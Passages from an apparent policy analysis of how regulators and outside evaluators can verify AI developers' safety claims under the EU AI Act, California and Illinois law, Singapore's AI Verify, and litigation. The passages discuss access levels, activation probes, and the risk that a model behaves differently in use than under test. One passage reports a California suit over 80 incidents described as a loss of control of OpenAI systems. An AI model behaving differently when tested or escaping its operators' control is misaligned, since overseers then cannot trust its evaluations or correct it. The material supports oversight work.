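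A review of 21 instruments discusses seven in detail and finds at least some gap in each. It gives an amber rating to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which covers the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks. It gives a red rating to California's SB-53, which requires developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. Singapore's AI Verify comes closest to closing the gap because it breaks its principles into specific tests, many of which need only queries.

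Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "correctly interpret" its output. The article does not specify how accurate an interpretation has to be or how anyone should verify it. A developer could arguably comply by supplying a heat map showing which words in a prompt influenced the answer, even though such maps are poor evidence of how the model reached its answer.

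The ratings are open to question. Seth and Sankarapu have to infer A because the laws rarely specify a level of access. Their summary lists the same kinds of evidence for Article 55 and SB-53 but gives the two different ratings. They base V on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 and exclude one-off arrangements, so METR's new access at Anthropic would not count. This exclusion is reasonable, though, because a regulator cannot rely on access that a developer grants to one evaluator and could withdraw.

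One proposal would have the law limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry. It would also have voluntary access agreements include three kinds of internal evidence: simple detectors trained on a model's activations, experiments that swap activations between runs to find what causes a behaviour, and comparisons of the model before and after training.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the AI Act, which lets it test a general-purpose model itself when the developer's information is not enough to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and request access through programming interfaces or other suitable technical means, including the source code. It can fine a developer that refuses.

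With an interface alone, the Commission could sample its own harmful requests and measure how often the model complied. The source code could help it establish which model and filters produced the answers, and it could open ordinary accounts to check whether the public gets the same answers. The article does not mention weights by name, so a developer might dispute a request for them. The model's behavior in use might still differ from its behavior in the test, depending on how realistic the test was.

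Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models also agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Under the code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the code doesn't define these standards. Charnock and colleagues interpret them as query, grey-box and white-box access, respectively. The code is more specific about access for a developer's own evaluators. Apollo Research notes that it lists the chain of thought, activations and word probabilities as forms of adequate access. An outsider with only query access could measure the 2% rate, but would have to trust the developer about which model was answering.

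American states have moved more slowly towards outside checks. A California bill, SB-1047, would have required third parties to assess safety, but the governor vetoed it. Its successor, SB-53, relies on disclosure and incident reports, so the public can compare a developer's statements with one another but cannot independently test any of the four parts of the claim. California's registry of auditors does not help outsiders test them either, because being listed does not give an auditor access to a model.

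Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. An auditor with the developer's test records could check the score and which model produced it. The auditor would also need evidence from the service the public uses to check the other two parts of the claim.

States can also sue AI companies. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called a loss of control in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to produce internal records that the company would not show an embedded evaluator. Those records could reveal how the company obtained a score and what it knew about the model's behaviour in use.
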